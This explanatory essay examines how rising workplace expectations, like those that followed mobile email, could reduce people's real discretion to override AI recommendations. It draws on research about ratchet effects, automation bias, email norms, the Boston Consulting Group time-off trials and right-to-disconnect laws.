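# How rising workplace expectations could reduce human discretion over AI decisions

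## What the question is and what its terms mean

Many organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions that a person then approves, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, whom to interview, or whether to accept a software change. Rules and job descriptions usually give that person the final decision. If people at work came to expect a pace that leaves no time to disagree, this authority could lose its effect even though no rule had changed. Something similar happened with mobile email. *The Autonomy Paradox* (Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, 2013) found that professionals took it up for its convenience, and that it raised what they expected of one another. Some researchers fear that many small losses of this kind could add up to a "gradual disempowerment" of people in general, but the mechanism is easiest to see in a single office.

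In an invented example, a claims reviewer at an insurance company used to decide 20 files in an eight-hour day, which gave her 24 minutes for each. The company then installs an AI system that reads every file and recommends paying or refusing the claim. Her job description stays the same, so she may reject any recommendation, and no decision goes out without her approval. But her caseload, the number of decisions the office expects one person to review in a given time, rises to 200 files a day, which leaves 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. If she needs 20 minutes to read a file closely enough to find a mistake in it, she can do that for at most 24 files a day, and then she has no time for the other 176.

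The reviewer's formal authority, meaning a person's right to decide under a rule or job description, has not changed. Her discretion has shrunk, if discretion means a person's practical ability to reach a different decision from the one the AI recommends. Christie (1986), in *An Essay on Discretion*, notes that courts and scholars often use the word to mean simply the authority to decide. Christie also quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, for whom an official has discretion when the "effective limits" on the official's power leave room for a choice. Davis's definition fits the reviewer's situation better, because no rule stops her from rejecting a recommendation but she usually lacks the time to do so.

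Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of this gap in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A superior holds the right to decide, and a subordinate proposes a project. The superior learns enough to judge for herself with probability *E*, and each increase in *E* takes more effort than the last. If she learns enough, she picks what she prefers. Otherwise she approves the proposal, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. Rubber-stamping in this model is therefore the best an uninformed superior can do, not a sign of laziness, and it gives the subordinate effective control, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

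They then overload her. If she has *m* subordinates, her best level of effort satisfies

$$(1-\alpha e)B = g'(mE)$$

Here *B* is what her preferred project is worth to her, *e* is the chance that a subordinate knows enough to propose something, *α* is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g′* is the added burden of a little more effort. If files take the place of subordinates and the quality of the recommendations stays fixed, the left side does not depend on *m*, so the product *mE* cannot change either. With ten times as many files, the reviewer is one tenth as likely to know enough about any given file to decide it for herself. Less worryingly, the equation also implies that a sensible reviewer looks less hard as recommendations improve, because *αe* rises and the left side shrinks. The superior in the model chooses how much effort to spend, whereas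 the claims reviewer has to work at the pace other people expect.

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, skill and standing to change the outcome, none of which is needed just to sign off on a decision. According to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, recruiters who accept a recommendation without reviewing the data violate the legal requirement of human control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note more generally that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Counting overrides (human decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation) does not show whether an office's review is meaningful, since good recommendations and inattentive reviewers both lead to few overrides. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay level. This is a better warning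 sign, though practice or clearer files could also make reviews faster.

### The expectation ratchet

Suppose no one at the insurance company ever ordered reviewers to close 200 files a day. The AI system saves every reviewer effort on each file, and a few use the saved time to close more files, perhaps out of ambition or because the backlog bothers them. The others see the higher totals on the team's screen. After some months, managers plan around those totals and colleagues take them for granted. A reviewer who still closes 20 files a day now looks slow, although the same work earned her praise a year earlier.

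This is an expectation ratchet, a process in which extra speed or output, once people see it, becomes the minimum they expect and seldom comes down again. The office expects her to finish 200 files, which leaves 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. That is only enough time to agree with the AI, though nobody in the office expects her to agree with it.

The term refers to a pattern that researchers have described under several names. Mazmanian and colleagues called their version the autonomy paradox, because choices that each professional saw as free added up to less freedom for all of them. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, a 2026 article on an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 employees, uses the phrase "workload creep". It describes a cycle in which AI sped up some tasks, people came to expect more speed, and the faster pace made them rely on AI more and attempt more with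 it. Expectations there rose less through explicit demands than through what "became visible and normalized in everyday work". Both studies support the claim that expectations can rise by themselves. Neither was designed to measure how often people accept an AI recommendation, so the link from a faster pace to less discretion needs separate evidence.

### The economists' ratchet effect

Economists already use the word "ratchet" for something else. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses planners who base next year's target partly on this year's performance. An enterprise under such a planner must weigh the reward for a good result now against the harder target that will follow. Workers face the same problem when they expect high output to bring a higher quota or lower pay per piece. Their sensible response is to hold back, which economists call the ratchet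 effect.

*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) reports an experiment at Texas Tech University that produced this effect. Participants stuffed fundraising envelopes for two ten-minute periods at 20 cents each. In one version, anyone who finished more than 29 in the first period earned only 10 cents each in the second. Under that rule, even the fastest workers could earn more by slowing down in the first period. Someone able to fill 54 envelopes and then 63 would earn $18.40 by stopping at 29 in the first period, but $17.10 by working at full speed in both. Participants on a fixed rate averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period, while those who faced the pay cut averaged 29.4. Of those facing the cut, 71% finished 29 or fewer, compared with 24% of those on the fixed rate.

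The expectation ratchet predicts the reverse, that people will openly do more and the standard will rise to match. The two cases differ in whether a person can protect herself by holding back. The envelope stuffers knew the rule, and each could keep the higher rate by limiting her own output. When the expected pace depends on what a whole office does, one person's restraint changes almost nothing, while she gets the benefits of doing more (a cleared backlog, a manager's good opinion) at once. She may not even see that her own work adds to the pressure. In *CrackBerries*, an early report on wireless email, Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates noted that users regarded the growing pressure as independent of their own use of the devices.

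Cardella and Depew also ran a version that more closely resembles an office. They put participants in groups of seven and cut the rate for the whole group if four or more members went over 29, so each person could hope that others would slow down instead. Output averaged 33.5, not statistically different from output under the fixed rate, and about five members of each group went over the limit. When groups had three minutes to talk before starting, the average fell to 31.7 and 53% of participants finished 29 or fewer. People facing much the same threat may therefore hide their capacity or show it, depending on whether their own restraint affects the outcome and whether they can agree on it with others. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial holding back in an experiment without a competitive labour market and almost none with one, so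 claims reviewers who compete for jobs would presumably show their speed.

Cardella and Depew chose an envelope task partly because the quality of the work hardly varies, so any extra output had to come from effort or a better technique. A claims reviewer in an office can also increase output by looking less closely at each claim.

### Automation bias, deference and habituation

Quick approvals can also come about with no change in what anyone expects.

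Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates errors of omission from errors of commission. A reviewer makes an error of omission if she misses a forged invoice because the AI failed to flag it. She makes an error of commission if she refuses a valid claim on the AI's recommendation, even though the clause that covers it is open on her screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

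The evidence that time pressure causes automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the findings as inconsistent and perhaps dependent on the task. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that some people follow wrong advice even after looking up information that could have corrected them. The reviewer could therefore have shown automation bias even when she had 24 minutes per file. With two minutes, she can approve a bad recommendation without any bias, because she never reached the evidence against it.

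Deference means accepting an AI recommendation without forming an independent judgement. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" for a very similar idea, adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both depend on whether the advice was right, whereas deference depends on whether the person judged it independently. A reviewer who accepts 200 correct recommendations without judging them independently has deferred 200 times and made no mistake. Another who studies a file for an hour and lets a wrong recommendation persuade her has over-relied without deferring. Accuracy statistics can therefore miss a large rise in deference as long as the AI is usually right.

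Habituation is paying less attention to a request after seeing many similar, harmless ones. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Their users can become habituated to permission prompts, which are messages asking the user to allow one action. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention, a state called approval fatigue. Even a programmer working alone at home, without colleagues or a quota, can develop it.

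Automation bias and habituation describe how one person handles advice or requests, and deference describes what that person does with a recommendation. A norm is what people in a group expect of one another. If the claims reviewer moved to a company that still expected 20 files a day, her old company's norm would no longer apply to her, but she would keep her habits and biases, at least for a time. In practice, the causes reinforce each other. A higher caseload brings more requests to get used to, and deference may be the only way to keep up with it. But the distinction limits what each kind of study can prove. An experiment that tests people alone at a screen can measure automation bias but cannot show that expectations in any workplace have risen.

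### What the comparison with email requires

For AI recommendations to follow the course of mobile email, expectations would first have to rise without anyone ordering it. The technology company in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* fits this condition, since it offered its staff AI tools without requiring anyone to use them, but it is only one company. If a director instead sets a quota of 200 files, the reviewer still has less time for each file, but the director has made a decision, has to answer for it and can withdraw it.

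People would then have to cut review time before anything else, and this is the weakest part of the comparison, because extra output can come from other places. Employees at the same company prompted AI systems during lunch and just before leaving their desks, so part of the additional work came out of their rest time. Its engineers spent more time on review than before, because colleagues brought them AI-assisted code and half-finished pull requests (proposed changes to a software project that someone reviews before they are accepted). If that is the usual result, AI will lengthen the working day much as email did and leave the role of human judgement largely unchanged.

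Individuals would also have to be unable to opt out. The reviewer's right to reject a recommendation lets her opt out only if she can use it often and still keep up. Ten careful rejections at 20 minutes each would take 200 of her 480 minutes and leave about 88 seconds for each of the other 190 files. If she can return to a slower pace without harming her pay, her prospects or her standing with colleagues, then her fast approvals are a choice, and it would be an exaggeration to call them a loss of discretion.

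Finally, the change would have to persist after the reason for it has gone. If the pace drops back as soon as an audit finds bad decisions, it is a fluctuation rather than a ratchet. With a ratchet, managers would still plan for 200 files after the audit, and a reviewer who did 20 would still look slow. An eight-month study can show expectations rising, but it is too short to show whether they would ever come down.

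## How mobile email changed what counted as being available

In November 2004 Research in Motion announced that it had reached two million users of the BlackBerry, a pocket-sized device that sent and received email over a mobile network. It was silent and its messages could wait, so people used it in places where they would never have taken a phone call. It sold better as a convenience than as a tool for urgent messages. Carrigan (2016), in *Convenience rather than urgency as a driver of constant connectivity*, quotes an account of the early marketing in which a frequent traveller says he dreaded the evening hours he spent in hotels downloading and answering the day's email, and would "pay anything" for a tool that helped.

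### More control and more pressure

Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates studied what happened once such people had mobile email. Their 2005 paper draws on 69 interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours. They interviewed all 27 employees of a small venture capital firm, so their account of that office does not come only from enthusiasts. They also held 22 interviews at a law firm with 270 lawyers, 12 with other investment professionals and eight with spouses.

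Most users liked the device. Mazmanian and colleagues report that it relieved stress, because people could follow events at the office from anywhere and step in before a small problem grew. They saw themselves as monitoring their work, not as being monitored. Yet they expected others to read messages within hours, and they felt growing pressure to be reachable themselves, which they did not connect with their own habits. People could plausibly feel both in control and under pressure. A lawyer who answers a message at ten in the evening, for example, feels that she chose to answer, but the message still feels like a demand. The colleague who sent it may feel the same way about the messages he answers.

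The interviews showed no clear differences by gender, rank or family situation. The lack of a clear difference by rank is weak evidence that colleagues created the norm among themselves, because if only junior staff had felt the pressure, their bosses would be the obvious explanation. But the researchers were still coding the interviews, and they could easily have missed a moderate difference in a sample of 61 working people.

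Interviewees at both firms agreed that reading email during a face-to-face meeting was rude, and many of them did it. Mazmanian and colleagues found little evidence that people told each other what they thought of it. A newcomer at one of these meetings would therefore have seen the behaviour without learning of the disapproval, and could reasonably have concluded that nobody minded. (People also misjudge how fast a reply the sender of an email expects.)

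In *The Autonomy Paradox* (2013), Mazmanian and colleagues built on these early observations to argue that professionals were torn between wanting autonomy and being committed to colleagues and clients. Bader and Kaiser's *Autonomy and Control?* describes the paper's method as repeated interviews with 48 professionals from different organisations. Each used the device to work "anywhere/anytime", which felt like freedom, but ended up using it "everywhere/all the time".

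By the researchers' account, the professionals did not feel frustrated or trapped. Someone could object that people who feel in control have not lost anything, and the professionals might have agreed. Mazmanian and colleagues reply that these users rationalised the loss by describing constant contact as something they needed in order to be flexible and accountable. This reply is not entirely satisfying, because it allows the researchers to count contentment as a symptom of the loss. A better answer is that the device made it easier for professionals to choose whether to answer a given message now or in an hour, but left them less free to be out of reach for a whole weekend, even though no rule forbade them to switch it off. Their position resembles that of the claims reviewer who may reject any one recommendation but cannot reject many and still keep up.

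### From a convenience to an obligation

A lawyer who uses mobile email to clear twenty messages at an airport boards with an easier mind, but each reply she sends lands in someone else's inbox. When everyone at a firm carries a device, people are more tempted to send messages in the evening, according to a summary of a talk by Yates (2014), in *CrackBerrys*. Carrigan adds that people who know they can reach one another at any moment stop fixing their plans in advance and rearrange them right up to the meeting, which creates more messages. Some messages then really are urgent, because the senders have come to rely on quick answers.

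Next, other people see the quick replies. Yates and her colleagues examined 48-hour email logs at a firm that had used BlackBerrys for four years. They found that people checked their devices often but answered in batches, replying immediately only when a matter was pressing. Nobody else can see the checking, so a sender who gets a reply at 10:40 p.m. learns only that the other person was reachable at that hour, not what she gave up to answer.

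In a hypothetical case, a partner emails a draft contract to an associate at eight on Monday evening. It needs three replies: the associate's comments, the partner's revision and the associate's approval. If both answer email only when they arrive at work each day, the replies go out on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday morning. If both carry a BlackBerry and answer within an hour, they finish by eleven that night. The client then receives the contract on Tuesday and could come to think it normal for this work to take one evening. In MIT News' *MIT Sloan study asks*, an early report on this research, Mazmanian notes that BlackBerry use affected expectations about how fast work would be done as well as who would be available. People could therefore be expected to finish the task in a message quickly, as well as read it.

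After enough evenings like this one, people come to expect quick replies from one another. Bader and Kaiser, summarising the 2013 paper, describe a loop in which email volume grows, correspondents feel more committed to responding, and their view of an acceptable delay changes. People who used to check their email regularly then respond faster, which gives everyone else further evidence that faster responses are possible.

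Finally, users lose the option to disconnect. Users told Yates's team that they stayed in contact so as not to miss "something that's blowing up", but over time they found it impossible to disengage, even on holiday. Mazmanian told MIT News about a group of partners who discussed their BlackBerry use at an annual retreat and agreed on shared guidelines. Afterwards they still could not stop using the devices in firm meetings, even though they were the most senior people in their organisation and had written the rule themselves. This is ambiguous evidence of an expectation ratchet, because many users called themselves addicted, and a habit would explain the partners' behaviour about as well as a norm. The rule also concerned manners in meetings, not the speed of replies.

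### The cycle of responsiveness

Leslie Perlow, a professor at Harvard Business School, described a similar loop at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, where she later ran experiments in reducing it. In a survey reported in The Fiscal Times' *Is Your Staff Sleeping with Their Smartphones?*, more than a quarter of the firm's managers and professionals said they slept with their smartphones. Seventy per cent checked them within an hour of getting up, and over 90% worked at least 50 hours a week.

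Perlow calls the loop a "cycle of responsiveness". She says some of the pressure is legitimate, because clients have real emergencies, and that technology makes it easier to pass the pressure on. But she told The Fiscal Times that people got "out of control" because team members felt they had to be "on" for one another all the time, and that together they had made the work even less predictable.

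A client might email a manager a question at eight in the evening. If the manager asks two consultants, and each of them asks an analyst, one outside request has produced four internal ones. All five recipients will remember a client who needed something at night, although the client wrote only to the manager and might have been content with an answer in the morning.

The research on BlackBerrys explains how convenience could raise expectations without any outside demand. Perlow starts from a real demand and distinguishes the pressure clients create from the pressure colleagues add. A team can't decide to end its clients' emergencies, but it could in principle stop adding to the pressure they cause. The distinction also makes the theory easier to test, because if clients caused nearly all of the pressure, changing a team's internal habits would bring its members little relief.

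Perlow told the Harvard Gazette (2012) that she chose Boston Consulting Group because its people were "an extreme case" of the demands that workers face. She reasoned that if change was possible there, it should be possible almost anywhere. That makes the firm a sensible site for an experiment in change. But fewer people in an ordinary office sleep next to their phones, so the firm is a poor place to learn how strong the cycle is in most workplaces.

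### How much the device explains

Professionals worked long hours before mobile email existed. *Why Are You Always on Your Phone?* cites reports from as early as 1991 of longer and more intense working time. *Laptops in the Living Room* names mobile phones, laptops and wireless internet alongside mobile email as technologies that weakened the separation between the workplace and private time. Someone who saw a tired lawyer with a BlackBerry in 2005 could easily have blamed the BlackBerry because it was new, and overlooked the earlier rise in working hours and the other technologies.

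Barley, Meyerson and Grodal (2011), in *E-mail as a Source and Symbol of Stress*, give the best reason to suspect that people did this. They combined quantitative and qualitative data and found that the more time people spent on email, the more overloaded they felt. People who processed more email also felt better able to cope. Both results fit the BlackBerry interviews surprisingly well. The feeling of control that comes from getting through messages is a reason to go back to the inbox, even though time spent there goes with feeling overloaded.

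Barley and colleagues found no evidence that email's connection to overload is explained by longer working hours, or that it weakens among people who work the same number of hours. They argue that email had become a symbol of overload. The features of the medium and the norms surrounding it led people to single out email as the cause, which distracted them from other sources of overload in their jobs. Someone who blames a full inbox, for example, may not notice that her department has lost two employees and kept all its projects. *Email Load Workload Stress and Desired Email Load* extends this idea, suggesting that people who come to see email as the reason for their stress will want less of it. Receiving less email will not help them much if the stress has another cause.

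The argument is a problem for the mobile email studies, which rely heavily on users' own accounts of what caused their situation. When a lawyer reports that the BlackBerry changed what people expect of her, she may be describing a change in the firm's clients or finances that happened in the same years. But the argument does not refute the autonomy paradox. Time spent on email did predict overload, so email was more than a symbol. The paradox also concerns expectations of availability, which could rise even if total hours stayed the same.

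Workplaces like these also gave people other reasons to stay available. The consultants whom Perlow studied accepted the demands on their time in return for high pay, which reached millions of dollars a year for the most senior partners. A junior consultant who hopes to become a partner has a reason to answer messages at midnight, whatever device she owns. Superiors can also ask for more. Cavazotte, Lemos and Villadsen (2014), in *Corporate smart phones*, interviewed professionals at a Brazilian law firm whose employer had provided their phones. These lawyers, too, valued the autonomy and saw work spread into their private lives, so the pattern is not limited to the United States. But they complained about demands from superiors. When a boss sends late messages and expects answers, the change fits less well with the idea of a norm that nobody ordered. Yet many of these lawyers also asked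 for better smartphone connections.

The device can also draw people into work without a colleague's involvement. Bader and Kaiser recount the case of Claire, a 33-year-old marketing professional who worked three days a week and was interviewed for Melissa Gregg's research. Claire was grateful that she could catch up after putting her son to bed, and she found it relaxing to sit on the couch with her husband while they both worked on their laptops. But wherever the laptop was in the house, it also reminded her of work she could be doing.

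The most informative comparison is between two groups of employees at a shoe company, the in-house lawyers and the travelling US sales force. Mazmanian followed both groups from the introduction of the BlackBerry through more than three years of use. Her 2009 doctoral thesis, *Understanding the BlackBerry*, reports that the lawyers turned the possibility of constant access into a social constraint, while the salespeople used it to gain autonomy and personal time. Since both groups had the same device, the device alone was not enough to produce the paradox. Neither was the company's culture, unless it differed a good deal between departments.

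Her later article on the same company, *Avoiding the trap of constant connectivity*, traces the difference to what members of each group assumed about one another. The lawyers assumed that everyone used email in much the same way, while the salespeople assumed that people's habits varied. A lawyer who got a reply at 11 p.m. would therefore take it as what lawyers at the company do and feel she had to do the same, while a salesperson would learn only that this particular colleague likes to work late. The article also points to differences in the groups' occupational identity, in the material side of their work, and in how vulnerable and visible their members were.

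Mazmanian could not assign people at random to be lawyers or salespeople, and the two jobs differ in many ways besides assumptions about email. The salespeople were already on the road, so they may have gained more than desk-based lawyers did from a device that let them leave the laptop closed. Even so, the comparison supports a fairly definite conclusion that mobile email made it easy for expectations of availability to escalate, but whether they did depended on how the work was organised.

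### Attempts to measure the change

None of the interview studies compared its teams with similar teams that went without the device. Most also began late. The firm in Yates's study had used BlackBerrys for four years when the researchers arrived, so the claim that expectations had risen rested on people's memories of earlier years. The email logs don't rely on memory, but they cover only 48 hours, which is too short to show a trend. The people in these studies were also mostly lawyers, investors and consultants, who have demanding clients, high pay and more control over their hours than most workers. Call centre staff with fixed shifts might never develop such a norm, or a manager might impose one on them in a day.

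Quantitative studies since then have mostly measured stress and attention. Czerwinski, Johns and Iqbal (2016), in *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace*, followed 40 information workers for two working weeks with computer logs, biosensors and daily surveys. More time on email was associated with more stress and lower self-rated productivity. The study improves on interviews because software recorded the time, but it doesn't show whether email caused the stress, since a crisis at work would raise both stress and the number of messages.

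An earlier experiment avoids this problem by taking email away. In *A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons*, Mark, Voida and Cardello (2012) cut off 13 workers' email for five working days and compared their behaviour with their own baseline. Without email, the workers switched between tasks less and concentrated on each for longer. The sample is tiny, but here the direction of the effect is reasonably clear. The experiment provides little evidence about expectations, because everyone else in the organisation kept their email and presumably kept the same expectations. A test of the ratchet itself would need to introduce a device to some teams and not to others, ask both groups what reply time they considered normal, and ask again a year or two later. It would then need to remove the device and check whether the answers went back.

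CMSWire's *Keep Your Head Above the Email Floodwaters* describes the study closest to the claims reviewer's problem. As people's email load increased, they replied faster, wrote shorter replies and ignored more of their messages. At about 100 messages a day, they answered only 5%. Many of the other 95 presumably needed no answer, and people could ignore some of the rest. The claims reviewer can't ignore any of her 200 files, because each one needs a decision, so she has to work longer or spend less time on each.

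## Why no one had to order the change, and how some teams reversed it

A lawyer who answers an email at 10:40 p.m. probably thinks the sender wants an answer that night. Often the sender would have been happy to wait. Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, measured this misunderstanding in eight preregistered experiments with 4,004 participants. Participants recalled or imagined either receiving or sending a work email, then rated how strongly the sender expected and wanted a quick reply. Receivers gave higher ratings than senders in all eight.

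### Misjudged expectations

In the last experiment, 427 full-time employees in the United States imagined either receiving or sending an email with a non-urgent question in the evening, after their organisation's working hours. On a scale from 1 to 7, receivers rated the expected speed of reply at 3.82 on average, while senders rated it at 2.89. When the email included a short note that this was "not an urgent matter" and that the colleague could get to it at any time, receivers' average fell to 2.97. Senders' average was 2.82, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

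The note contained no new information, because everyone's instructions had already described the question as non-urgent. Receivers knew the question could wait but were apparently unsure whether the sender thought so too. People can easily make this mistake in an office where nobody discusses how fast they want answers.

Senders may account for some of the gap, because someone who imagines emailing a colleague in the evening has a reason to deny, even to herself, that she wants a quick answer. In a supplementary experiment, neutral observers gave ratings between those of senders and receivers, and Giurge and Bohns concluded that both sides misjudge, receivers more so. The experiments used imagined or remembered emails from colleagues, so the results may not hold for a message from a boss. The gap is also less reliable during working hours, when a claims reviewer does her job. The last experiment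 found no gap during those hours (3.59 for receivers and 3.63 for senders), although some earlier ones did.

Each experiment captured a single moment, so none of them can show expectations rising. A simple model with invented numbers shows how such an error could raise them. Suppose that in month *t* senders are content with a reply within *x*ₜ hours. Receivers believe that the limit is only a fraction *k* of that, and reply accordingly. Senders notice the faster replies and shift what they expect a fraction *w* of the way towards them. Then

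$$x_{t+1} = (1-w)x_t + wkx_t = [1-w(1-k)]\,x_t$$

If senders start out content with 12 hours, *k* is 0.75 and *w* is 0.5, the acceptable delay shrinks by an eighth each month and is down to about 3.2 hours after ten months, even though nobody in the model wants faster replies. If everyone then starts adding an honest note, the misunderstanding clears up, *k* rises to 1 and the delay stops shrinking, but it stays at 3.2 hours because senders have got used to that.

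### Two colleagues and two stable outcomes

People can also have good reasons to answer at night. *The detachment paradox* (Buechel and Solinas, 2025) found across 16 studies that managers know switching off after work improves employees' well-being and performance, yet see employees who switch off as less promotable. The studies had more than 7,800 participants, according to USC Marshall, Buechel's business school. Managers apparently take switching off as a sign of weak commitment. *The Detachment Paradox* (Solinas, 2021), an early account of the project, reports that the penalty feeds a culture in which workers do not switch off.

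These findings are compatible with Giurge and Bohns's, because a colleague who sends a question at night may not care when the answer comes, while the manager who decides on promotions notices who is still answering.

Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, report to such a manager. Every evening, each either answers email or leaves it until morning. The table gives invented scores for how well each does, with Ana's first.

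| | Ben waits | Ben replies tonight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana replies tonight** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither person can do better by changing course alone. Two outcomes here are stable. If both wait, each scores 4 and would drop to 3 by replying. If both reply, each scores 2 and would drop to 0 by waiting, because the manager would then see one committed employee and one slow one. If only one replies, the outcome is not stable, because the other can go from 0 to 2 by replying too. Ana and Ben could therefore end up answering every night although both would prefer that neither did, because either of them would do worse by stopping alone.

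Whether Ana dares to wait depends on the probability *p* she gives to Ben waiting too. Waiting earns her 4*p* on average and replying earns her 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so she should wait only if *p* is above two thirds. In a team of five, where a single late-night reply makes everyone who waited look slow, she needs all four colleagues to wait. If they decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to wait. A friendly appeal to answer fewer emails at night would rarely give her that much confidence.

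With these scores, Ana does worse if she replies alone than if both wait. But if replying alone wins her a promotion, raising that score from 3 to 5, she does better by replying whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben. Both waiting is then no longer stable, so an agreement to wait will last only if someone enforces it.

### The Boston Consulting Group trials

*Making Time Off Predictable* (Perlow and Porter, 2009) describes what happened when a firm did enforce such an agreement. The first trial at Boston Consulting Group involved a team of four consultants and a new client whose business the firm very much wanted. Each consultant had to take one full day off in the working week, without checking email or voicemail. Because this left everyone working 80% of the usual time, the firm added a fifth consultant so the client still had the equivalent of four. In the second trial, members of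 another team had to stop work at six o'clock on one scheduled evening a week, and the firm added no staff.

Both teams resisted. In the first week, one consultant said the firm would probably promote someone who worked long hours over someone who got a day off. Much the same fear keeps Ana answering email. Consultants felt guilty about breaking the rule if they worked during their time off, and guilty about their teammates if they did not. They still took most of the time off. In the first trial, they took 90% of their days off in the right week, and 68% on the scheduled day or another day they had chosen for personal reasons. For the nights off, the figures were 98% and 86%.

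Ten more teams then tried a night off. Each month, their members rated the statement "I feel respected for setting boundaries" from 1 to 7, and the average rose from 3.7 in the first month to 5.2 in the fifth. This rating is the most relevant to the coordination problem because it concerns how people thought others would treat them if they slowed down. By the fifth month, everyone on these teams wanted the same rule on their next project, as did 76% of the rest of the office.

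Knowledge at Wharton, in a review of Perlow's later book, reports that the first night-off team's average week fell from 64.5 hours to 57.7, more than one free evening would be likely to save. The team met every week to discuss whether people were getting their nights off, and such meetings led teams to question other habits. Consultants on one project asked their leader to stop handing out new assignments late in the afternoon. Some teams designed programs that held late-night emails until morning. The meetings seem to have mattered as much as the rule, since teams that kept one and neglected the other had noticeably worse results. A rule alone had also failed the partners who agreed on BlackBerry guidelines at their retreat.

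The trials are weak evidence about the size of the effect. Perlow and Porter did not assign teams at random, and most of their outcomes are the consultants' own ratings. They deliberately picked demanding projects, which makes the success more impressive, but the teams also got an unusual amount of help. Partners had to attend the weekly meetings, and the firm took some consultants off client work to serve as full-time facilitators. People who receive this much attention from their superiors might well report feeling more respected even without the rule.

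The partners' support is a flaw in the design, but it also helps explain how the rule worked. Partners influence promotions, so when they told a team to take the night off, its members had much less reason to fear doing so. The same rule would probably have achieved far less if junior consultants had agreed on it among themselves. The programme grew to 1,400 consultants by its third year, although Perlow found that even close-knit teams could easily return to their old habits.

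### What right-to-disconnect laws have changed

In principle, a law can do for a whole country what the partners did for a team. In 2017, France introduced the first right to disconnect, which lets employees ignore work messages outside working hours. Firms there with at least 50 employees must negotiate its terms with a union or employee representatives, but they don't have to reach an agreement. By 2025, 13 EU countries had similar provisions, according to *Working anytime, anywhere*, a report for the EU agency Eurofound (Blanco Ameneiros, Consolini and colleagues, 2026).

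Eurofound's *The never ending workday in flexible working Europe* compares countries using a 2024 survey. In France, 17% of employees reported work-related contact outside their hours at least several times a month, compared with 31% in the Netherlands and Sweden, which have no such law. The figure was 21% in Ireland, which relies on a code of practice. Data from a single date can't show that the French law caused the low figure, and Eurofound notes that Dutch and Nordic workers have more flexible hours and may find such contact more normal. People also don't always use a right they have. In an earlier survey that Eurofound commissioned in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain, over 80% of workers received work messages outside their hours in a typical week, and almost nine in ten respondents answered at least some of them.

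Regier (2026), in *Who Benefits From Right-to-Disconnect Legislation in Europe?*, used a stronger method. Among employees whose jobs suit telework, Regier compared changes in well-being in five countries that adopted right-to-disconnect measures with changes in countries that did not. Happiness rose by 0.20 standard deviations, a modest gain, and working hours did not change significantly. But the gain in happiness almost disappeared when Regier averaged the effects by group of countries instead of by how long each country had had its law.

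Well-being improved in France and Belgium, while Spain, Ireland and Portugal showed no improvement or a decline. Regier attributes the difference to strong collective bargaining in France and Belgium, which lets workers use the right in practice. This fits the coordination problem, because a union agreement covers Ana and Ben at the same time. But the comparison includes only five countries, and the data for Ireland and Portugal end about a year after their measures began. Life satisfaction also fell in Portugal even though its law, which forbids employers to contact staff outside working hours, is stricter on paper than the French duty to negotiate. Regier points to weak enforcement.

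Australia gave the right to disconnect to individual employees. Since August 2024, or August 2025 in small businesses, they may refuse to read or answer work messages outside their hours unless the refusal is unreasonable (Cooper Grace Ward, 2026). After a year, the law firm Baker McKenzie concluded in *Australia* (2025) that the law appeared to have had limited effect. Doraisamy (2026), in *Why the Right to Disconnect has ‘largely been a non-event’*, reports a survey in which 58% of employers believed the law had improved productivity and engagement, but only 10% had changed how they communicated with staff after hours. Karlie Cremin, a chief executive interviewed by Doraisamy, suspects that people who fear for their jobs do not dare to use the right.

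One Australian figure suggests a larger change. HRD's *Right to disconnect sparks complaints—but delivers wellbeing gains* cites Centre for Future Work data showing that unpaid overtime fell by a third, from 5.4 to 3.6 hours a week, after the law began. Without a comparison group, the data cannot show how much of the fall the law caused.

*Are Right to Disconnect Laws Good for Companies?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) suggests that employers don't lose money when their staff slow down together. It covers listed companies in 28 OECD countries, 11 of which adopted right-to-disconnect laws before 2024, and finds that profitability rose after the laws took effect. This is reassuring about the cost of the laws, but higher profits are not evidence that anyone answered fewer emails at night.

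Evidence from Germany casts some doubt on how much collective rules achieve. *The Myth of Restrictive Working-Time Agreements* (2026) reports that in West German firms that left collective bargaining, the weekly hours of full-time employees rose by only about 11 minutes in the long run. The agreements may have barely restrained working hours, or people may have kept to the old hours after the rule had gone, which would suggest that a collective rule can create a norm that outlasts it.

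### What AI reviewers would have to agree on

The history of mobile email suggests that people can reverse a norm of this kind, but mostly through rules that cover a whole group and that a powerful person backs, and rarely through individual resolve. The claims reviewer's right to reject an AI recommendation resembles the Australian employee's right to ignore a message. Either person can use the right without colleagues joining in, but then faces the consequences alone.

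A rule modelled on the night off would require every reviewer at the insurance company to read ten files closely each day. Each reviewer would then have 280 minutes left, enough for 116 more files at the current pace, so the daily target would have to fall from 200 to 126. Managers could check every week whether reviewers had read their ten files closely, and nobody would look slow for doing so.

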